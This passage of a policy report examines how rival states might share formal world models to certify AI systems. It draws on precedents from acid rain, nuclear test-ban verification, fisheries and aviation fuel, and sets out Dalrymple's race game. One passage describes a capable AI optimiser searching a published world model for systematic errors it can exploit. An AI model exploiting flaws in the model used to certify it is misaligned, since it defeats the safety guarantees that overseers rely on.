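According to an HAI brief by Zhang and colleagues, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a learned world model, which generates an environment from data, is fit for safety-critical use. Early benchmarks measured whether generated video looked good and moved smoothly. Newer ones test whether it obeys basic physics, and video from leading models still does not do so consistently. This finding does not serve the commercial interests of Nvidia and Google, which have funded HAI, or of Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief and runs World Labs, a company that sells such models. A formal model is easier to examine because its assumptions are written down, but a high score on any of these benchmarks would not validate one either.

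Governments have begun to build institutions for testing AI systems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024 as a group of national AI institutes, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members have jointly tested AI agents, as well as language models in several languages, largely to learn how to make results comparable between countries. These tests do not establish whether a description of a power grid or a hospital is correct. China was also not among the network's founding members.

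In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The closest existing practice to auditing a world model itself is in individual industries, such as when national authorities assess a car maker's simulator under UN rules.

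### What happens when someone corrects the model

Every certificate has to identify the exact version of the model it relies on. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. ARIA's tools are meant to keep a history of every version and to check a change without rechecking the entire model.

When a model turns out to be wrong, what should happen to the certificates depends on the correction. Suppose many controllers have certificates based on a reservoir with a surface of 1,000 square metres:

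| New finding | Effect on existing certificates |
|---|---|
| The surface is 1,200 square metres | They still hold, because the level rises more slowly than the model allowed |
| The surface is 800 square metres | Each needs a new check, and some will fail |
| There is an unmapped storm drain | The author has to add a variable, and every proof has to be redone |

In the second case, the water can rise by 2.5 millimetres per second instead of 2. With 10 seconds between readings and 20 seconds to stop the pumps, full power is safe only up to 4.925 metres, down from 4.94. A controller that reduces power at 4.9 metres gets a new certificate immediately, but one that waits until 4.94 has to stop or switch to its fallback.

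The people responsible also need to know which certificates depend on the false assumption. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers re-examine every other US-certified airliner for which they had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots. It also asked the FAA to alert regulators in Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Russia, whose aircraft might rely on similar guidance. The recommendations came almost eleven months after the first crash. Proof assistants can already list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a register of formal certificates could list the affected certificates within seconds, provided their authors had stated the assumption explicitly.

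Deciding whether to withdraw certificates takes judgement as well as speed. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond to the fault. It grounded the aircraft four months later, three days after the second crash. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and takes interim action after a fatal accident.

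Revocations also have to reach the gatekeepers. If each gatekeeper checks a central list before every approval, a network failure forces it either to block a safe plan or to rely on a certificate that may have been revoked. Short-lived certificates reduce this problem because they expire unless renewed, but an essential service then depends on whoever renews the certificates.

Under joint acceptance, that dependence would cross borders. If either state could revoke a certificate alone, it could shut down part of the other's power grid by reporting an error in the model. If both had to agree, a state that found a real error would have to keep honouring certificates it knew to be unsound. Each state could instead keep the right to suspend certificates on its own territory, as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft. That would protect its population from systems running there, but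 not from the effects of systems the other state kept running.

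## Earlier international agreements built on shared models

States have relied on shared models before, in agreements where a wrong number could make one of them lose money or military advantage. The best-documented cases concern air pollution, nuclear tests, whales and tuna, and aviation fuel.

### Whose sulphur fell on Scandinavia

In the 1970s acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and much of the sulphur that caused it came from chimneys abroad. A government could hardly ask its neighbours to pay for cleaner power stations without showing that the sulphur was theirs. Tracing it became the job of EMEP, a monitoring programme under the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which Western and Soviet-bloc governments signed in 1979. Norwegian and Soviet delegations had met in Moscow earlier that year to discuss the convention (UNECE, 2019).

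The programme divided the work among several centres. According to EMEP, one coordinates the chemical measurements and makes the laboratories' results comparable. A western centre models sulphur, nitrogen and ozone, and an eastern one models heavy metals and long-lived organic pollutants. The western centre has been in Oslo since 1979, and the eastern one was in Moscow.

The Oslo model uses weather data and each country's reported emissions to calculate where the pollution lands. Its main product is a set of tables, nicknamed "blame matrices" according to EMEP, that show how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country.

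Suppose two countries, A and B, each emit 100 kilotonnes of sulphur a year, and 10% of A's emissions and 2% of B's fall on the same lake district. The district receives 12 kilotonnes a year, which measuring stations can check. If A reported only half of its emissions, the model would predict 7 kilotonnes, but the stations would measure 12. This check mattered because governments reported their own emissions, and East Germany made its environmental data a state secret in 1982.

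The split between A and B is harder to check with the stations, because shares of 8% and 4% also add up to 12 kilotonnes. Comparing days when the wind blows from A with days when it blows from B helps, but the estimated split still depends partly on the model.

In the first sulphur agreement, in 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, "or their transboundary fluxes", by at least 30%. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did so without using an integrated model. By agreeing to a flat cut, the countries mostly avoided the question of blame. A flat cut is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands.

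Negotiators of the next agreement, the 1994 sulphur protocol, used a model called RAINS. It came from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna that the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had founded in 1972 so that scientists from both blocs could work together. RAINS combined EMEP's tables with each country's cost of cutting emissions and with *critical loads*, the amounts of pollution that ecosystems can absorb without damage. Given a target, it could search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it. Negotiators used it extensively for this purpose, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*.

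They worked from a target of closing 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and the critical loads. Say the lake district can absorb 2 kilotonnes. The gap is then 10 kilotonnes, and deposition has to fall by 6 kilotonnes. If A and B make equal cuts, each has to halve its emissions, which removes 100 kilotonnes in all. If A acts alone, a cut of 60 kilotonnes is enough. If cutting a tonne costs the same for both, the cheapest solution is therefore for A to make all the cuts.

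Country A now has a strong reason to dispute its 10% share. If the real shares are 8% and 4%, A's cut leaves 7.2 kilotonnes falling on the lakes instead of 6, and B should have contributed more.

Governments could check such results themselves. IIASA distributed about 900 copies of RAINS to governments, companies, academics and environmental groups in more than 50 countries, according to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*. EMEP released the code of the Oslo model in 2008.

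Governments also did not have to follow the model's results. In 1994, several accepted smaller or later cuts than RAINS had calculated for them, so the model served more as a starting point for bargaining than as a rule. A detailed analysis of its uncertainties, funded by the British government, came only after the protocol, in *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* by Suutari, Amann and colleagues.

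The eastern centre worked for EMEP from Russian territory until 31 December 2023, according to ESC "EAST", the Russian organisation that continues its modelling. That was more than thirty years after the Soviet Union dissolved and almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### A 150-kiloton limit

The dispute over nuclear tests concerned a much smaller model, essentially one equation with one contested number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

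Detecting tests of that size was easy, but estimating their yield was harder. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how a group of seismometers in Norway once detected a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away.

Seismologists first measure the P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and convert their size into a magnitude, m. They then apply a formula based on explosions of known yield. Most of the explosions available to American experts had taken place in Nevada. For large tests there, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

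log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × m − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits them well. An explosion of the same size therefore registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, and analysts have to subtract a correction from it before using the formula.

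Take a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.05. Without a correction, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.05 − 4.95 = 2.6125, and 10 to that power is about 410 kilotons. The result changes quickly as the correction grows:

| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Calculated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.05 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 5.85 | 230 |
| 0.35 | 5.70 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 5.60 | 112 |

Each change of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.33. The Soviet Union would have broken the treaty by a wide margin if the correction were 0.2, but would have stayed well within the limit if it were 0.45.

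Evernden and Marsh write that the US government settled on a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence presented at the time pointed to at least 0.40. The Office of Technology Assessment reports, less critically, that panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction and that the government increased it several times.

The accusations continued anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact, and in 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The constants in the official American formula were secret, so Soviet scientists could not repeat the calculation behind the charge. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. Some such results are expected, since about half of all tests at exactly the limit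 will measure slightly above it.

Seismologists could test the correction without Soviet help. An explosion also produces surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 made the two estimates agree at the Soviet Union's Arctic site, and 0.45 worked better at Semipalatinsk.

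Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests. They thought the local rock or small errors in the formula might explain this figure, and saw no proof of cheating. Another group of seismologists used a correction of 0.35 and somewhat different measurements, and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests at the site. Both groups concluded that the evidence did not show a violation, although they disagreed on the yields.

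The treaty's own remedy was a protocol requirement that each side hand over geological data and the yields of two explosions in each distinct testing area, so that the other side could calibrate its formula. But the exchange would happen only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that Soviet yields could be measured well enough. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the other's reported yields.

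### Measuring each other's bombs

Scientists outside government acted first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Kazakh site. Soviet engineers also set off chemical explosions of known size there.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable and shortens the working part. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which happens faster in a larger explosion. The method depends on the properties of the surrounding rock but not on the hot mantle under Nevada.

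*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) then used seismic waves and existing curves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurement. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used a different type of wave, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres, and got 118 kilotons. The curves predated the explosion, so this was a real test of prediction.

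However, one explosion provides calibration only for the rock around it. NORSAR (1989), a Norwegian seismological centre, compared its recordings with yields published by the Soviet Union. It found that the relation between P-wave magnitude and yield differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of a single testing area. A larger site might need several calibration explosions, each valid for a different part of the site.

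The treaty came into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. This made little difference by then, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

### A catch rule for several possible oceans

A joint experiment could settle the test-ban dispute because both sides knew what to measure. Fisheries scientists often have several models that fit the same records but lead to very different catch limits, and finding out which is right may take decades of fishing.

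Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes of fish grows by 12% a year according to one model and by 4% according to another. A fixed catch of 8,000 tonnes a year is safe under the first model but wipes out the stock in about 18 years under the second. The two sides don't have to settle the growth rate if they agree to catch 3% of whatever the latest survey finds, because the stock then grows under both models, by about 9% a year under the first and 1% under the second.

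Such a rule, called a *management procedure*, specifies in advance which data to use and how to calculate a catch limit from them. Scientists test it by simulation. They assume that one of the candidate models is true, generate the imperfect data that surveys would produce if it were, and apply the rule to only those data. The rule sets a catch, the simulated stock responds, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. The scientists then repeat the test with the other models and compare how the rules perform.

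They can also test a rule against bad data. If the surveys in the example overstate the stock by half, the fleet actually takes 4.5% a year, and the slower-growing stock shrinks by 0.5% a year. A more cautious rule of 2% would prevent this decline despite the error, but the fleet would catch less.

This is the closest precedent for a world model with several possible futures, all of which a proof must cover. It is weaker because simulations only sample the futures, and the scientists generally accept a rule that succeeds often enough instead of requiring one that can never fail.

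### The whaling procedure that nobody voted into use

The International Whaling Commission's scientists were among the first to use this method. The commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and its Scientific Committee then spent years testing rival rules for setting catches if whaling resumed. Each rule had to work despite false catch records, biased surveys and sudden die-offs. The winning rule needs only past catches and survey estimates, and permits no catch from a stock below 54% of its estimated original size.

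The committee recommended the procedure unanimously. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. The commission accepted the procedure the following year but would not use it until members had also agreed on inspection and other controls, which they never did. Norway, which had objected to the suspension, used a version of the procedure to set its own catches.

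The science was largely sound. But many members opposed commercial whaling even if it did not threaten whale populations, so they had no use for a procedure for deciding how many whales to kill. A model that everyone considers sound can still fail politically if using it leads to an outcome that some states reject for other reasons.

### Tuna after the lawsuit

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) began in 1994 with Australia, Japan and New Zealand as members. The three countries disagreed about whether the stock was recovering. In 1998 Japan started an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota, saying the extra catches would provide the missing evidence. Australia and New Zealand thought this endangered the stock and took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

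The tribunal ordered a halt to the extra fishing in 1999, but a year later an arbitration panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order. Neither ruling settled how many fish there were. The CCSBT attributes the breakdown to high uncertainty about the stock, conflicting views on how to resolve it, competing assessment methods, and the lack of an agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit.

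In 2002 the members started work on a management procedure with help from outside scientists, and by 2005 they had chosen one. Evidence from Japanese fish markets then suggested that for many years boats had caught far more tuna than they reported. The commission cut Japan's quota by about half and set the procedure aside. The rival models all depended on the same catch records, so comparing them could not have revealed a false number in those records, even though the models had seemed to cover the uncertainty.

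The scientists rebuilt the set of models and added scenarios for unreported catches. The members also agreed that if they had not finalised a procedure by 2012, the catch limit for that season would drop to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes unless they decided otherwise, according to the CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure*. The limit at the time was about 9,400 tonnes, so a country that blocked agreement risked losing more than a third of its catch.

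The CCSBT adopted the Bali Procedure in 2011, and its scientists used the procedure to recommend catch limits for 2012 to 2020. Those limits rose from 10,449 to 17,647 tonnes as the stock recovered from about 5% of its original spawning size to about 20%. The procedure can account for only part of the recovery, because the commission had already cut catches before adopting it.

Every three years, the commission's scientists use the full set of models to estimate the state of the tuna stock. The commission sets the catch using the rule, not this estimate, so a lenient assessment does not give anyone a larger quota. Further rules cover exceptional circumstances in which the procedure may no longer be suitable.

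One weakness of the Bali Procedure was that it relied on an aerial survey of young tuna, which ended in 2017. Scientists therefore had to design and test a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which the commission adopted in 2019. It estimates the number of fish partly from genetic samples, which scientists use to identify recaptured tagged fish and to match parents with their offspring.

### Two answers for soybean jet fuel

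In the aviation case, the parties could not even wait for better measurements. Under CORSIA, a scheme of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), airlines offset some of their emissions. They can reduce the amount they must offset by using certain alternative fuels, so ICAO has to say how much greenhouse gas each fuel causes.

Part of the calculation covers growing the crop, making the fuel and transporting it. The disputed part is *induced land-use change*. If American soybean oil goes into aircraft, food companies may replace it with palm oil, and someone in Indonesia may clear a forest to grow more palms. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because it is the difference between the real world and one in which the oil went to the food companies.

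ICAO used two economic models. GTAP-BIO simulates the whole economy, while GLOBIOM, from the same institute as RAINS, covers farming and forestry in more detail. The US and EU delegations supported different models, according to *Understanding the indirect land use change analysis for Corsia*, a critical account by the environmental group Transport & Environment. The consultancy Cerulogy (2019) notes that GTAP-BIO had mainly been used to study American demand for biofuels and gives results for a single point in time.

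The teams first compared their data. One large difference was in emissions from tropical peat, which releases carbon dioxide for years after a grower drains it to plant palms. The American team assumed 95 tonnes per hectare a year and GLOBIOM's team assumed 61. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Fuels* (2025), they overlaid a map of peatland on a map of Indonesian palm concessions, weighted newer measurements by land type, and both adopted 38.1. They also used that figure for Malaysia, because there was no public map of Malaysian concessions.

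This removed some disagreements caused by old data, but it also made the models less independent. If 38.1 is too low, both models now have the same error, so their agreement on peat is not evidence that the number is right.

For several fuels the results stayed far apart, so ICAO's experts applied a fixed rule:

- If the two results are within 8.9 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, take the average.
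- If they are further apart, take the lower result and add 4.45 grams.

The 8.9 grams are a tenth of the value for ordinary jet fuel, which is 89, and the 4.45 grams are half of that.

For jet fuel from US soybean oil, GTAP-BIO gave about 20 grams and GLOBIOM about 50. The gap of 30 is well over 8.9, so the rule gives 20 + 4.45, or about 24.5. This matches the original value in ICAO's *CORSIA Default Life Cycle Emissions Values for CORSIA Eligible Fuels* (2025). Growing the beans, making the fuel and transporting it add another 40.4 grams. The choice of land-use value decides whether the fuel is any better than kerosene:

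| Land-use value used | Grams | Total with 40.4 added | Compared with 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTAP-BIO alone | 20 | 60 | 32% lower |
| ICAO's rule | 24.5 | 65 | 27% lower |
| Average of the two | 35 | 75 | 15% lower |
| GLOBIOM alone | 50 | 90 | Slightly higher |

A fuel qualifies only if its life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions are at least 10% lower than those of ordinary jet fuel. Soybean fuel qualifies, but it would not if GLOBIOM's estimate of its emissions were correct.

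Once the gap exceeds 8.9 grams, the higher result no longer affects the value. The value for soybean fuel would still have been 24.5 even if GLOBIOM had given 500 grams. That may be a reasonable way to stop one extreme model from determining the value, but it is unsuitable for a safety proof, which must hold even if the model with the worse result is correct.

Another weakness of the arrangement is that Farzad Taheripour, one of GTAP-BIO's developers, also led the land-use subgroup (Malina, Prussi and Taheripour, 2022, *Method for establishing lifecycle greenhouse gas emission factors for sustainable aviation fuels*). This does not imply misconduct. In such a small field, the people who understand a model well enough to judge it are often those who built it.

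ICAO revised all the land-use values in June 2025, and the value for US soybean fuel fell to 22.5. Most of the old values remain valid for fuel made through 2029, which gives producers time to adapt. For one fuel made from European miscanthus, a tall grass, the land-use value rose from −22 to −9 grams, so producers can still claim an extra 13 grams of savings through 2029 that ICAO's newer calculation does not support.

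### Why these models were easier to share

Better access to evidence did more to end the test-ban dispute than better modelling. Scientists had published evidence for a large correction in the early 1970s, but the accusations lasted until Americans could put instruments in Kazakhstan. RAINS benefited because a sceptical ministry could run it on its own computer. Keeping the American yield formula secret had the opposite effect, because the Soviet side could not examine the accusation against it.

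Rules for handling disagreement also helped, though they differed in quality. The tuna commission's rule penalized delay, and the commission used simulations to look for a catch limit that worked under every plausible model. ICAO's rule produced a number airlines could rely on, but it largely discarded one model's answer. Both rules were easier to accept because the stakes were moderate. A wrong value for soybean fuel means more emissions but can be changed at the next revision, and the tuna commission can reduce the catch if it sees the tuna decline.

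These agreements are also not a fair sample, because they all reached at least a working model. Negotiations that collapsed before producing a model leave much less of a record. And except in the nuclear case, most of the countries involved were partners who had a dispute but no reason to fear that the other side would use the model to gain a military advantage.

The models were narrow. The test-ban dispute depended on one correction, and RAINS covered a few pollutants and a few dozen countries. Experts could learn the whole subject and argue about each important number, as they did with peat. A world model for a hospital or a national power grid would contain thousands of such numbers, many of them local facts that no foreign expert knows.

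The negotiators also had time, because what they were modelling changed slowly. The test-ban treaty took 16 years to come into force, and the tuna commission took nine to get from its first plans to a working procedure, but the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same and tuna take about a decade to mature. AI changes much faster, as ARIA's cancelled project suggests.

The largest difference is that the earlier agreements did not face a capable optimiser, whereas an AI system could try thousands of plans against a model in an afternoon. People did look for loopholes in those agreements. Tuna boats under-reported their catches, and American experts worked out how a country might hide a nuclear test. It could set off the bomb during an earthquake, disguise it as a mining blast, or muffle it in a huge underground cavity, which can make the signal up to 70 times smaller. After decades of study,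 experts knew of only a few such methods, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that none was credible above 10 kilotons.

The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that random measurement error does not help a cheat, who cannot know in advance whether a given test will be measured as too large or too small. Only a systematic error that the other side has failed to recognise is worth exploiting. An AI system with a copy of the world model could search for such errors. Publication made RAINS easier for governments to trust, but publishing a world model would also make this search easier.

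## Whether rival states would accept a shared model for AI

Rival governments would have to decide whether the trust they gain from a published world model is worth the exposure. Ammann thinks certificates suit rivals better than test results do. If a company reports that its AI system passed tests, an outsider needs to know who chose the tests, how hard the testers tried and what they skipped. Answering those questions for a foreign government usually means revealing commercial or strategic secrets. Anyone can check a formal certificate, so in her view two parties can rely on it without trusting each other.

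Her examples are the claims that nobody has flagged a particular DNA sequence as dangerous, and that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed number of operations to train an AI system. These are favourable cases because they need only a very small world model. The second requires a description of some chips and meters, which two hostile governments could probably agree on. A claim such as "this controller will not black out the grid" requires a description of the whole grid, which would be much harder to agree on.

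### Dalrymple's game

Even a perfect certificate is useful only if states want certified systems. Dalrymple modelled the choice states face as a simple two-player game in an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). Each player chooses between "safe design" and "mainstream" development. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute danger is over. Mainstream development has no such restriction. A player's best outcome is to win the race with unconstrained AI that turns out well, which is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players.

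The other assumptions are:

- Mainstream development ends in an accident with probability 50%, and safe design with probability 0.6%.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win the race. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.
- Losing to an unconstrained rival leaves a player with 10% of the winner's value, if there is no accident. Losing under safe design costs at most 1%, because Dalrymple expects such a project to share its benefits.
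- Safe design yields only a fraction α₀ of unconstrained AI's value for T years, and the full value after that.
- Players discount future value by 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time.

The last two assumptions determine α, the share of unconstrained AI's total value that safe design retains:

α = α₀ × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

If the research takes 10 years and safe systems yield 16.9% of the value in the meantime, α is about 66%. One player's expected payoffs are then:

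| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes almost entirely from a 95% chance of winning the race and a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. If both players race, each gets half the average of 1 and 0.1, or about 0.28.

In this game, each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call it a *Stag Hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both playing safe and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. Certificates could matter a great deal because they might raise each player's estimate of that likelihood.

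If safe design retains less value, with α between about 28% and 51%, the game becomes a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both players would be better off if both chose safe design, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Mutual defection (both racing) is the only equilibrium, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains. When α is below about 28%, the game is a *Deadlock*, in which both players prefer a race to joint restraint.

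| | Years of research | Value retained meanwhile | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Dalrymple thought people saw it in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| An intermediate case | 20 | 5% | 39% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| How people might see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag Hunt |
| His estimate of the reality after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 66% | Stag Hunt |

In the intermediate case, each player gets 0.38 if both show restraint and 0.28 if both race, but a player who races alone gets 0.49. Most of the difference between the rows comes from how many years the research takes. If safe systems retained 17% of the value but the research took 30 years, α would be only 34%, and the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

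### What the game assumes about accidents

The 50% accident risk is the assumption most open to challenge. ARIA describes it as the "minimally confident" figure, the one to use when nothing favours either outcome, so it is not an estimate based on evidence. The result also depends heavily on it. With the payoffs from the 10-year case, the game is a Stag Hunt only if the risk is above about 34%. A government that puts the risk at 20% would expect a payoff of 0.79 from racing against a rival that chooses safe design and 0.66 from choosing safe design too, so it would race. If the risk is above about 93%, a player should choose safe design even against a rival that races. Dalrymple published a similar sensitivity analysis with a lower discount rate, and the game changes in the same order as the risk increases. However, his analysis assumes that the players share one estimate of the risk, which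 real governments may not.

The 0.6% risk under safe design depends on the world model, since a certified system is only as safe as the model used to certify it. In the 10-year case, joint restraint remains an equilibrium until a player believes that certified systems have about a 24% chance of causing an accident. On these assumptions, two states could cooperate even if both considered the certificates mediocre. However, joint restraint would no longer be an equilibrium if either state concluded that the model was worthless.

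Dalrymple's game also has only two players, and neither can cheat in secret. A state that could claim to use safe design while racing would get the benefits of both choices, and its rival would know that.

### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would convince scientists worldwide that the safe route could take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. Governments could then agree to follow it. His plans for international work were more modest: joint workshops, research visits and working groups, mainly with countries whose citizens Britain exempts from security vetting for sensitive research. These include the United States but not China or Russia.

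In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple abandoned the search for a team to adapt AI models to the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He also wanted quicker results. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires.

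In a revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed the move of £18 million into tools and judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027. According to ARIA, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser to it.

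This is one funder's view, but the funder had more reason than most to hope for consensus. The new goal also does not depend on joint acceptance, since a verified firewall protects the country that installs it whatever other countries do.

Resilience could also weaken the case for cooperation in Dalrymple's game. Suppose better defences cut the accident risk of mainstream development from 50% to 20%. A race would then be worth 0.44 to each player instead of 0.28, but the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and both players would miss the 0.66 they could have had by cooperating.

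### Reasons to bias the model

Negotiators would know which systems would pass under a proposed model. In the grid example with a sudden loss of 3 GW, suppose companies in state A sell controllers that respond within 2.5 seconds, and companies in state B sell cheaper ones that take 4. If the model's lowest inertia is 2 seconds, a controller has 2.67 seconds to respond and only A's products pass. If the lowest inertia is 3.5 seconds, a controller has 4.67 seconds and both pass. A's delegation will probably find the evidence for 2 seconds more persuasive, and B's the evidence for 3.5. Neither would have to invent evidence, because real records can support both views.

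An omission can also be valuable to the state that finds it. If A's engineers discover that the shared model leaves out a way to make B's grid fail, A's government could report the omission or keep it secret for use in a future conflict. Intelligence agencies already face this choice with software flaws. Reporting the omission would also protect A's own grid, which is a stronger reason to report it if the two grids are alike.

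### What a zero-knowledge proof can hide

A useful model of a national grid would include the settings at which power stations disconnect, and those settings would also help anyone planning an attack. The problem is worse for military systems. To prove that a drone never leaves its permitted area, engineers have to model the jamming it might meet, and an adversary who reads the model learns how much jamming would be enough to defeat that guarantee. States would probably keep such systems out of any international scheme.

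Zero-knowledge proofs can protect some of this information. Suppose A has a secret model of its grid and a secret controller:

1. A publishes a cryptographic hash of the model and another of the controller, which commits it to those exact files without revealing them.
2. A produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed controller meets a public safety specification in the committed model.
3. B runs a checker on the zero-knowledge proof and learns that the statement is true, but nothing about the power stations, the controller's design or the argument.

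B still can't tell whether the certificate is meaningful. The proof in step 2 would be just as valid if A's model set the inertia at 100 seconds, or if it allowed no possible futures. And because B's experts can't read the model file, they can't notice if it is missing a causal pathway.

A could go further and prove, again without revealing the readings, that every measurement from 50 certified meters last year fell inside the model's ranges. B would then have to trust the meters, which it might do if its own engineers had built and sealed them. The proof would be good evidence against a false parameter, but it would not reveal an effect that none of the meters measures.

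A could instead publish the model's ranges and keep the local details behind them secret. B could then judge the main assumptions. But an attacker who read that the grid is safe for any sudden loss up to 3 GW would also know to aim for a larger one.

### Biological models are dangerous to share

A good model of which molecules harm people could also help someone design harmful ones. A gatekeeper uses the model to reject dangerous proposals, but a malicious user could run it over many candidates and keep the ones it rates as most harmful. A more accurate model is more useful for both purposes.

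Two governments might let a few vetted scientists examine a biological model in a secure building. They could also keep it on a server that only accepts or refuses each request, although a user who sends enough requests can gradually work out what the model contains. Restricting access goes against the usual advice to open a model to as many critics as possible, and it means that fewer people look for errors.

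A cruder model is safer to share. The rule against anything that could help a virus enter human cells rejects many harmless sequences along with the dangerous ones, so a list of its rejections is less useful to an attacker. A list of approved sequences reveals even less about what is dangerous. An over-cautious model therefore has an advantage in biology that it lacks on the power grid, but it would also block legitimate research.

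### Negotiating while AI changes

Talks as slow as those on nuclear tests would struggle to keep up with AI.

A model of a power grid can become inadequate when a company releases a better AI system, even if the grid has not changed. The stronger system finds errors in the model that a weaker one would have missed, so a model that was safe to optimise against last year may be unsafe this year. AI may also change the environment being modelled, for example if thousands of AI agents start trading electricity.

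States could therefore agree on a procedure for changing the model and leave individual changes to technical experts. The tuna commission did something similar when it adopted a rule for setting catches. But each update can determine whose systems pass, so governments may want to approve the updates themselves, which would bring back the delays.

### Proving safety in both sides' models

The states might not need to agree on one model, since they could require each AI system to be provably safe in every model that either nominates.

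Suppose state A thinks the grid's inertia is between 4 and 6 seconds, and state B thinks it is between 2 and 5. A proof that satisfies both states has to cover every value from 2 to 6, so a controller must respond within 2.67 seconds. The proof holds in reality if either state's model is sound, so the states don't have to agree on which model is right.

This arrangement also removes much of the difficulty with hidden models. B can ignore A's description of the grid, because the proof must hold in a model that B wrote. A could keep its controller secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that the controller is safe in B's model. But B knows little about A's grid, so it would start with wide ranges. If B assumes that inertia could be as low as 1 second, A's controllers must respond within 1.33 seconds. A can then let B install sealed meters, and if the readings justify it, B raises the lower limit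 to 2 seconds. A thus decides how much information to disclose in return for less restrictive certificates, provided B is honest about what the readings justify.

The two models must share some vocabulary. A safety specification about frequency makes sense only in models that represent frequency, so the states would have to agree on which harms to prevent and how to measure them.

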